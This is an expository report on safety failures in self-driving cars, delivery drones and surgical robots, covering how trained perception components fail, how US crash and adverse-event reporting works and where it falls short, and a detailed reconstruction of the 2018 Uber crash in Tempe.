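# Failures of self-driving cars, delivery drones and surgical robots, and what they imply for the safety requirements of systems that learn

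## The three machines and what is learned in them

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and surgical robots operate close to people, and software controls some or all of their actions. Programmers write part of that software as explicit rules. Any remaining parts are trained, which means that engineers collect examples, such as large sets of labelled camera images, and an algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match the labels. A machine is a learning-enabled system if at least one part that affects safety was trained this way. Many robotaxis and delivery drones meet this definition, but most surgical robots do not.

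All three machines are in ordinary use. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards* reports more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries by Zipline, almost half a million by Google's offshoot Wing and about 16,000 by Amazon's Prime Air. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first surgical robot in 1993.

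### One pass through the loop

When a robotaxi comes up behind a school bus that has stopped to let children off, the car repeats the same sequence many times a second.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Cameras pick up colour and lettering. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures shape and distance, and radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives these different strengths as the reason for carrying all three. The sensors produce pixel values, points and echoes, which do not yet identify objects such as a bus.

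Perception turns that data into a list of objects: a long yellow vehicle, stationary, 30 metres ahead, with red lights flashing, and a small pedestrian half hidden by its front bumper. Prediction estimates that the bus will probably stay put while its lights flash and that the pedestrian may walk out across the lane. Planning compares paths and speeds for the car and picks one, in this case a stop well short of the bus. Action converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle. The sequence then repeats with new sensor data as the car slows.

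An error early in this chain affects every later stage. If the perception system lists a school bus as a parked lorry, a planner working correctly will steer around it. A bystander who sees the car overtake a school bus will blame the planner. To locate the fault, an investigator needs the list of detected objects as well as the video.

Sometimes the car cannot continue because mud covers a camera or the street ahead is flooded. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) calls the response the fallback. Its goal is a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one example, the car switches on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. A stop in the lane can also qualify. The car may also request remote assistance, in which a person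 elsewhere gives it information or suggests a path without driving it directly.

The car must also perform a fallback when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the places, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for. A developer can exclude snow from the domain in writing, but the car must still detect snow using only its own sensors and perception.

Drones and surgical robots go through the same loop as self-driving cars, but stopping safely is harder for them. A drone can't pull over to the roadside. heise online's *Amazon Prime Air* describes an emergency procedure in which the aircraft hovers, then uses cameras and radar to search for a landing spot free of people, animals and objects. This fallback therefore depends on the drone's perception, which may have caused the emergency. A surgical robot can freeze and leave the work to the surgeon, but the patient is still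 in the middle of an operation.

### Which parts engineers train

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recounts that for more than two decades most driving software consisted of separate, rule-based modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights. Waymo has moved to a few large trained models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and their meanings, and a slower one, trained with Google's Gemini model, for scenes that need interpretation, such as a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is technically clear. A further component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Perception, prediction and planning therefore all use trained models. The full-size models are too big for a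 car's computer, so engineers train smaller "student" models to imitate them and use those to drive the car.

Waymo's system includes an explicit layer of objects and road elements that people and programs can inspect, rather than using a single network to turn pixels into steering commands. A validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it is partly trained and, according to the 2025 description, uses signals from the main model. If the main model never detected the child in front of the bus, it is unclear how much the check would add. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the common contrast between an end-to-end Tesla system and a Waymo system run by hand-written rules is greatly exaggerated. Waymo researchers have built a model that maps camera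 data directly to driving paths, but they reported that weak spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements stood in the way of real-world use.

The line between trained and hand-written software is easier to draw in a delivery drone. Amazon says it trained the perception software of its current drone, the MK30, to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. As it descends, the drone has to detect things like trampolines and clotheslines that satellite images may have missed. Amazon's *A drone program taking flight*, from 2019, describes an earlier model that checked the delivery spot simultaneously with stereo vision, which uses geometry to calculate depth from several viewpoints, and with detectors trained to recognise people and animals from above. Zipline's aircraft stays near 300 feet and lowers a pod that steers itself with two infrared cameras for depth and one colour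 camera. A Zipline engineer says the pod can tell flat concrete from a flat swimming pool. Depth alone would hardly be enough to distinguish them, so the pod presumably also uses some trained recognition.

Keeping the aircraft level and on course is a separate task, and engineers normally write the code for it by hand. Amazon has advertised for a technical lead for requirements and verification in drone guidance, navigation and control under DO-178C, the aviation standard by which developers trace flight software back to written requirements. By itself, the advertisement is weak evidence that Amazon also writes this code by hand, but it is consistent with the MK30's design, in which a separate computer monitors the flight control algorithm and can switch to a backup controller.

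The best-known surgical robot, the da Vinci, performs no task automatically. Its instruments follow the hands of a surgeon sitting at a console, and such a machine may contain no learning at all. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) reviewed nearly 38,000 database records and found 49 surgical robots with FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023. Only two had machine learning that the FDA recognised, which helped with aligning the robot to the patient, moving the endoscope camera and taking 3D measurements. Manufacturers advertised machine learning in three more, but the FDA summaries for those robots do not mention it. Someone investigating an accident with one of the three could not tell from the public file whether it had a trained component. Robots that learn to perform surgery by themselves, rather than to mark or measure what the surgeon sees,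 are still experimental.

### Levels of automation

ISO and SAE International sort driving systems into six levels. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, while the driver supervises throughout. Both count as driver assistance in this report, although the standard uses that name only for Level 1. From Level 3 upwards the machine performs the whole driving task and qualifies as an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 system may prompt a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, operates in a restricted domain and has to reach a minimal risk condition without help. A Level 5 system has to do the same but has no restricted domain.

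These levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not how well either performs them. A driver who ignores the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, considered two fatal crashes in which Ford Mach-Es in hands-free partial automation hit other vehicles from behind. The first victim's car was stationary in the centre lane of a Texas interstate. If a robotaxi had hit it, the failure to detect the car would have been the system's alone, but at Level 2 there is also the question of whether the driver was watching the road as required.

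Lee and colleagues sort surgical robots into five levels of autonomy. At Level 1, the surgeon controls everything continuously. Level 2 robots carry out preprogrammed actions for one task, and Level 3 robots plan a procedure for the particular patient and execute it under supervision. Levels 4 and 5 are high and full autonomy. Of the 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, and none were higher. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) describes the Level 3 robots as performing tasks such as suturing, but the three that Lee and colleagues list mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

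The scale for surgical robots is less settled than the one for cars. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues rate bone milling one level lower. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal also observe that this autonomy is programmed, not learned. The surgeon approves a plan and the machine executes a fixed sequence. A machine's automation level therefore doesn't show how much of it is learned. A robot can cut bone unaided with no trained part in it, while a Level 2 car that needs constant watching may depend on a neural network for every object it detects.

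### Why a trained part resists specification

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, and a safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system must or must not do to keep a hazard acceptably rare. Such requirements are fairly easy to state for hand-written code. For example, a car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 22.5 metres at 15 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. A programmer writes the formula into the code, and a tester checks the output against it and knows the code is wrong if the two disagree.

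Nobody can write the corresponding formula for "there is a child in front of the bus". Engineers supply examples instead: images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ. Training then searches for the parameters θ of a model f that make the average error

(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where L is a measure of how far an output lies from its label. The result may be millions of numbers that work well together and that no one chose individually. Waymo counts this as an advantage, since it lets "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". It also means that what the model treats as relevant stands in no document. The examples are the nearest thing to a specification, and they are incomplete, because they cover only what somebody recorded and labelled.

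The formula rewards a low average error, so errors gather in rare cases. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry. A model that misses every one of them loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy in testing, and it will go on missing overturned lorries on the road. A low average error also doesn't guarantee good performance on inputs unlike any of the examples. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that control policies learned from a fixed set of recorded data may behave unpredictably when conditions depart even slightly from what the data covered. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) argues that models with wide general training carry over better to new environments and changing conditions. Such training leaves fewer conditions unfamiliar, but it doesn't identify which ones remain so, as a safety requirement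 must.

Retraining a model to fix one error can cause others. A programmer can often correct a hand-written rule for school buses without touching the rule for fire engines, but a trained model uses the same parameters for both. Adjusting θ until the model handles school buses correctly also changes its output for other vehicles, usually slightly but occasionally enough to matter, so each fix requires retesting everything else. Waymo flags poor driving, turns it into new training data, retrains, tests in simulation and only then releases the new version to its cars. A program called the Critic grades the results, so that the driving model is not, in the company's words, "grading its own homework". But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model, so they could share a blind spot, and Waymo's descriptions give no measure of how likely that is. Changes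 in a model also complicate medical approval. Gumbs and colleagues point out that European device law assumes a product stays the same once certified, whereas software that learns may drift or degrade unnoticed.

A requirement such as "Stop for a school bus with flashing red lights" can still be tested on the whole car. It is harder to specify what the perception model must do for the car to comply, and in what light, at what distance and how often it must do it.

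### Three kinds of failure

If the robotaxi drives past the bus described earlier, one explanation is a broken component, such as a camera cable that has come loose so that no image arrives. The part no longer does what its makers built it to do, and the traditional remedies are better parts, spares and self-checks.

A machine can also fail when every component works but one is not good enough for the situation. For example, the camera delivers its image, but low sun washes out the red lights on a bus, and the perception model lists it as an ordinary bus. Engineers call the low sun a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in a system that is not broken. Most failures of learning are of this kind. A neural network that fails to detect a child has still done its arithmetic exactly as its parameters specify, so a self-check will find nothing wrong.

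The specification may also have been wrong. In that case, the car recognises the bus and its flashing lights, stops, and then drives on after three seconds, because whoever wrote the requirement treated the lights like a stop sign. The hardware and software work as specified. A trained part can learn the same kind of mistake if the people who labelled its examples followed a bad instruction.

Safety engineers already divide their work in roughly this way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers weak performance and faulty specification, and leaves broken parts to an older standard. Incidents often involve more than one kind of failure, and investigators can reclassify an incident as they learn more.

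Two Amazon drone crashes show why learning should not be blamed too early when a machine with trained perception fails. On 16 December 2024, at a test range in Oregon, an MK30 cut power to its propellers 217 feet up and fell to the ground. Four minutes later a second one did the same from 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) says they were flying through light rain, which would make rain a candidate for the triggering condition. But according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day, and the aircraft had wrong altitude indications while Amazon was testing a software upgrade. Both drones were autonomous and had trained perception on board, but a wrong altitude can come from a sensor and ordinary code, and even a flawless detector of people and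 clotheslines would not have kept either drone in the air. The backup sensors that Amazon had removed might have, and leaving them out was a design decision made by people.

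## How failures are reported and what the reports leave out

Officials investigate few failures as closely as the two Amazon crashes in Oregon. An event enters the official record only if somebody notices it and a rule requires a company or hospital to report it. Different agencies oversee cars, drones and surgical robots, so an event that would be documented in detail in one sector may go unrecorded in another.

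### Crash reports for cars

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety and can order recalls. Since 2021 it has collected crash reports on automated vehicles through a standing order that binds only the companies it names. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and covers carmakers, suppliers of automation and robotaxi operators. It covered 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's notice on renewing the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

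The duty to report applies if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This window includes crashes in which the system disengages or the driver takes over just before impact. The duty also covers a car that hits nothing if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision. The reporting deadline depends on the outcome of the crash and the level of automation.

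| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 5 days | No report |
| Lesser crash with damage above $1,000, or in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly report | No report |
| Another vehicle hits the automated car, damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report |

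Before June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, and every ADS crash, however slight, had to be reported. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA also dropped most duplicate reports from different companies about the same crash, because they added little and sometimes caused confusion. These are reasonable ways to reduce work, but the damage threshold can exclude crashes that an ADS error may have caused. For example, if a robotaxi stops for no reason in moving traffic and the car behind bumps it lightly, nobody has to report the crash.

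Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three entries an engineer would look at first: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative of what happened. The company must bracket the passages of the narrative it wants withheld, and NHTSA keeps them out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law limits what it can release, and did not change the order.

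NHTSA also declined to add near misses, fleet mileage or independent checks of the reports. It describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" that shows its investigators where to look, not as a basis for comparing companies. Speed matters more than accuracy for that purpose, so a company must report an allegation without waiting to verify it. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

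Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies testing automated cars to report within 10 days any collision that caused injury or property damage, without the federal order's $1,000 minimum for damage. They have also had to report their yearly mileage, which the federal order doesn't require. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls a "patchwork" of state ones. If California adopted the federal thresholds, the public would no longer see reports of some minor crashes that now appear only in the state's files.

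### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation uses crash reports along with complaints from the public, press coverage and manufacturers' own data. *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, an archived page from 2013, notes that no set number of complaints triggers an investigation. NHTSA describes comparing a model's complaint rate with that of similar vehicles in an older presentation on screening. This method works for the brake lines of a popular family car but is hard to apply to a robotaxi, which has no private owner to complain and hardly any similar vehicles to compare it with.

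Most investigations start with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the manufacturer a letter demanding information. It can then close the case, seek a recall or open a deeper engineering analysis. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall was adequate. Members of the public can also request an investigation by filing a defect petition, which the agency must grant or deny. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of four months for a petition, eight for a preliminary evaluation or a recall query, and 18 for an engineering analysis. A successful petition followed by a preliminary evaluation and an engineering analysis would therefore take 30 months if each stage met its target. A company that retrains its driving model regularly will have replaced the software under investigation long before then.

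Most recalls never involve this process. According to Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a law firm's guide for the car industry, manufacturers usually find the defect themselves. They then have five working days to file a recall report, which describes the defect and its remedy, estimates how many vehicles have the defect, and gives a chronology of the company's decision. For a system that learns, this report is often the most informative public document, because it can connect a behaviour to particular software releases. But the manufacturer writes it and doesn't have to publish the logs behind it.

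The NTSB works separately and can't order a recall. It investigates only the road crashes it considers significant, and it looks for probable cause, not a legal defect. Even the NTSB depends on the manufacturer for data. In its investigation of the two fatal Ford crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford's technicians had to extract and decrypt the records. The module from the Philadelphia car held useful data, including the distance of the vehicle ahead and the system's confidence in that detection, at five readings a second. But it covered only the last two seconds before impact, and the same module in the San Antonio car had not recorded the crash at all. The NTSB found that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that the cars were in hands-free mode.

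### One filing, field by field

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's one-page public summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists the vehicles (Model Y and Cybercab, model year 2026) and their estimated number (1,000), and gives the allegation in one sentence. It also lists four incident reports, none of them from Tesla. One is in the agency's own complaint system and is probably the petition itself. The other three are social media posts with video. There were no crashes, so the standing order would not have brought these drives to NHTSA's attention.

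To reproduce the fault, an engineer would need the car's speed and the place and time of each drive, since school-zone limits usually apply only at certain hours. The videos may supply these, but they can't show which software version was running, whether the perception system read the sign or its flashing beacon, whether the car's map contained the lower limit, or what the planner's target speed was. With that information, the engineer could tell whether the car missed the sign, had an outdated map, or was designed to drive slightly over the limit. Retraining the perception model would help only if the car had missed the sign. The summary includes none of this information, nor how often the cars pass through active school zones, so the three filmed violations could come from a few dozen such trips or from many thousands.

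If a car had hit a child in the zone, Tesla would have had to file a crash report, which contains more information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data collected before the 2025 amendment, lists the posted speed limit, road type, lighting and weather, and has separate entries for the system, hardware and software versions. The amended order refers to a single "automation feature version", which it describes as a trade name or other designator. A company could presumably enter a product name there without saying which software release the car was running. The narrative is the only part of the report that might describe what the car detected and predicted, and the company can ask to have that information withheld.

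### Drone accidents and "non-action events"

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but a drone flight counts as an accident only if somebody dies or is seriously injured, or if the drone has an airworthiness certificate or approval and sustains substantial damage. Operators must also notify the NTSB of certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls or a collision in the air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the operators, has its own reporting thresholds. Pilots of drones under 55 pounds have 10 days to report a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property. Amazon flies under air-carrier rules and exemptions, which have separate reporting conditions.

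On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. Its propellers were damaged, but it landed itself and nobody was hurt. Amazon reported the event and the FAA began an investigation, but the NTSB told the magazine Flying that it was a "non-action event". A month earlier, the NTSB had opened investigations after two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Both drones were substantially damaged and their batteries caught fire. The NTSB also investigated crashes at Amazon's test range in Oregon. It probably treated the Waco event differently because the drone was less damaged, and the definition of an accident excludes most minor damage.

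That is a sensible way to ration investigators, but it works badly for learning-enabled systems. A drone that hits a cable in a customer's garden reveals the same weakness in detecting thin obstacles whether it survives or burns. The NTSB usually ends an investigation with a public report that gives a probable cause. The FAA seldom publishes its findings on a minor drone incident in comparable detail.

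How much these systems are used is also poorly known. In November 2025, the latest delivery total that Flying magazine had for Amazon's drones was a 2023 figure of just over 100. Anyone calculating a crash rate that month would have had to guess the number of flights.

### Surgical robots and the MAUDE database

The FDA collects adverse event reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that would likely cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Surgeons and patients can report voluntarily.

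The malfunction rule covers some near misses. If a robot arm freezes and the surgeon finishes by hand without harm to the patient, the manufacturer may still have to report it. American crash reporting for cars and the definition of a drone accident do not cover such cases. *Adverse events in robotic surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and Leveson, 2016) used an automated language-processing tool to analyse FDA reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, and found that device malfunctions contributed to many of the incidents.

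The FDA has not verified the narratives in MAUDE, its database of medical device reports. The reporter may not know whether the instrument, the software or the surgeon was at fault, and filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. MAUDE doesn't record how many operations took place, so a rise in reports may only mean that hospitals bought more robots. The FDA also lets manufacturers of some types of device summarise similar malfunctions in one report, so a single entry can represent many events.

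Errors by a trained component are especially likely to go unreported. If guidance software marks the wrong edge of a tumour and the surgeon notices, the hospital may see no reason to file a report because nothing has visibly broken. If the surgeon doesn't notice, the result may look like an ordinary complication.

### The three systems compared

| | Cars | Drones | Surgical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
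| Trigger for a report | Crash above a threshold, with automation on in the last 30 seconds | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or a listed serious incident | Death, serious injury or a malfunction that could cause them |
| Near misses | No | Only listed types, such as flight-control failure | Some malfunctions |
| Exposure | Not in the federal data; some companies publish miles | Occasional company announcements | No count of operations |
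| Software version and logs | Version sometimes confidential; logs stay with the company unless an agency obtains them | Mainly through an NTSB investigation | Version seldom stated; logs stay with the manufacturer |
| Who determines the cause | Usually the manufacturer; NHTSA or the NTSB in selected cases | NTSB for accidents; otherwise the operator and the FAA | Usually the manufacturer |

In all three sectors, usually only the company that built or operates the machine has a full record of what its software did. Outsiders can, with difficulty, count harmful events, but they can rarely tell from a first report whether a trained component was responsible.

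### How the record becomes skewed

Under-reporting is worst for driver assistance. The NTSB found that Tesla had filed 2,439 Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had filed fewer than 10 each. Tesla's systems may crash more often, but the NTSB thought that could not fully explain so large a gap. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports began with that data. Ford's data programs did not transmit airbag deployments, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a message board and of the Philadelphia one from the NTSB. The car in Philadelphia had called the emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether hands-free driving was on.

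The order makes this possible because a company's duty to report begins only when it has "notice" of a crash. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any company technically able to receive the data. NHTSA correctly answers that notice already includes information from any source, including the press, but this broad definition doesn't help when no information arrives. A carmaker that collects less data will also have less to report. The NTSB has recommended a more direct remedy, in which NHTSA would require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes.

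The ADS figures are more complete, since robotaxi companies watch their fleets closely. They are also inflated relative to the Level 2 figures, because the reporting thresholds for ADS crashes are lower. NHTSA expects about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year and 3,704 for Level 2 systems, though Level 2 systems are installed in millions of cars. Unless reporting has risen steeply, even the Level 2 estimate is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's data, which imply fewer than 3,000 reports in four and a half years.

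Failures that nobody has to report tend to become known only if somebody films them. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo cars and school buses because of a media report, with no crash on file, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Video is more likely to expose faults that a bystander recognises at once. To a bystander, a car that detects a pedestrian a second late but brakes just in time looks the same as one that detected the pedestrian promptly.

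Counting the reports can also give misleading totals. NHTSA's public data download page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, cautions that several reports may describe one crash. The agency adds an identifier to link them, but the link can fail when a vehicle number is missing or wrong. Companies have also labelled Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2. The 2025 amendment makes counts harder to compare over time, because a fall in reported minor ADS crashes after June 2025 could come entirely from the new damage threshold. NHTSA cited comparability with older data as a reason for keeping the 30-second window.

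The lack of mileage data is the oldest of these gaps. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed that recommendation in 2026 as "unacceptable action", and two months later NHTSA again declined to collect mileage through the order.

### Incident databases

Some organisations collect news reports to fill the gaps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents that covers many countries and industries and sets no minimum level of damage. The monitor can include events that regulators did not require anyone to report, and a researcher can use it to find similar failures in cars, drones and hospitals in one search. But it depends on what journalists knew at the time, and software writes some of its summaries and explanations.

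The entry on the Oregon crashes, OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident*, has a summary marked as AI-generated. The summary attributes the crashes to "an AI malfunction" in which rain caused false lidar readings of the ground, although the NTSB recorded no rain that day. The entry also lists recognition and object detection among the system's tasks. A researcher who counted perception failures by the monitor's labels would include both drones.

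## Cars that failed to recognise people and obstacles

"Recognition failure" can cover very different faults. A car may never detect an obstacle, or it may detect it in good time but misclassify it, misjudge its speed or fail to predict that it will move. In the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact.

### From detections to tracked objects

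A perception system processes sensor data in frames, often ten or more a second. In each frame a detector, now usually a trained model, marks clusters of lidar points or areas of a camera image as objects. It gives each object a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, and discards any that score below a threshold.

One camera or lidar frame usually gives an object's position but not its speed, so a second program, the tracker, links detections over time. For each object already on its list, the tracker calculates where the object should be now and looks for a new detection near that spot. If there is a match, it updates the object's position, speed and heading. The tracker starts a new track for any detection that matches nothing, and deletes a track that has gone unmatched for too long.

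A car needs several frames to estimate an object's speed from its changing position. At ten frames a second, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 14 centimetres between frames, which may be little more than the measurement error. Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line between the sensor and the object. A person crossing the road at right angles to that line has almost no speed along it, so her radar reading resembles that of a stationary object such as a signpost.

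If the detector misses an obstacle, the planner treats the road as empty. If it assigns the wrong class, the planner still receives an obstacle but gets a poor forecast of its movement, because the software may predict that a pedestrian will cross the road but that a bicycle will ride along it. In a related error in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi misclassified the type of collision it had just been in. If the tracker loses an object, it also loses the object's history and has to estimate its speed from scratch when it reappears.

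Even a tracker that works well has difficulty with hidden objects. When a van passes in front of a pedestrian, the detections stop although she is still there. If the tracker deletes hidden objects after half a second, it will lose track of her, but if it keeps them all for a minute, the car will brake for people who have already left.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit her at 39 mph. The table is based on data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

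| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
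| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan fails; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel |

The changing labels were so harmful because Uber's software stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. It then relied on a "goal" assigned to each class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. As the woman walked steadily towards the car's lane, the software therefore kept switching between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the adjacent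 lane.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could still have predicted the woman's crossing from her observed speed if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not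 designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have intervened, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. After the crash, Uber addressed both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the systems.

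### Sensing or processing?

The NTSB's figures indicate that the car detected the woman early enough to stop. At the first radar detection it was travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second, and she was about 107 metres ahead. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in 28 metres (v²/2a) if full braking had begun at once. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so full force took 1.4 seconds to arrive. The car would have travelled about 25 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, or 41 in all.

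The car therefore had well over twice the distance it needed, even under its own cautious limits, and could have begun braking as late as roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. Gentle braking from the first detection would also have been enough. At 2 metres per second squared, the ordinary rate for a traffic light, the car would have stopped in 98 metres.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. Braking at once within Uber's limits would have slowed it only to about 35 mph. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres if the full force arrives instantly, but real brakes take time to reach full force. The crash was therefore very hard to avoid by braking alone, though the car could still have hit her more slowly. With the faster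 build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The decisive delays came after the car's sensors had picked up the obstacle. The misclassification and the discarded history used up the time in which the car could have stopped comfortably, and the suppression then used up the time left to reduce the force of the impact.

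Volvo's simulation of its own system supports this. In 20 variations of the woman's movement, automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, but they show that braking in the last second and a half could make a large difference.

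Machine learning was only partly to blame. The unstable classification probably came from a trained model, and a better one might have recognised a person with a bicycle. But people wrote the rules that discarded the pedestrian's past positions, treated unknown objects as stationary and suppressed braking. If the software had kept those positions, it could have projected her path into the car's lane however it classified her.

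Uber changed that rule so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version included other changes.

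### The operator's part

Uber relied on a human operator to compensate for these limitations. She was alone in the car and had placed her phone low in the centre console, where it was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes or so before the crash. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it.

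The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a night-time test on the same road, a police officer could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres), but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. The operator had completed that route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People monitor poorly when almost nothing happens, yet Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown what the remaining one was doing. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's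 impairment and decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

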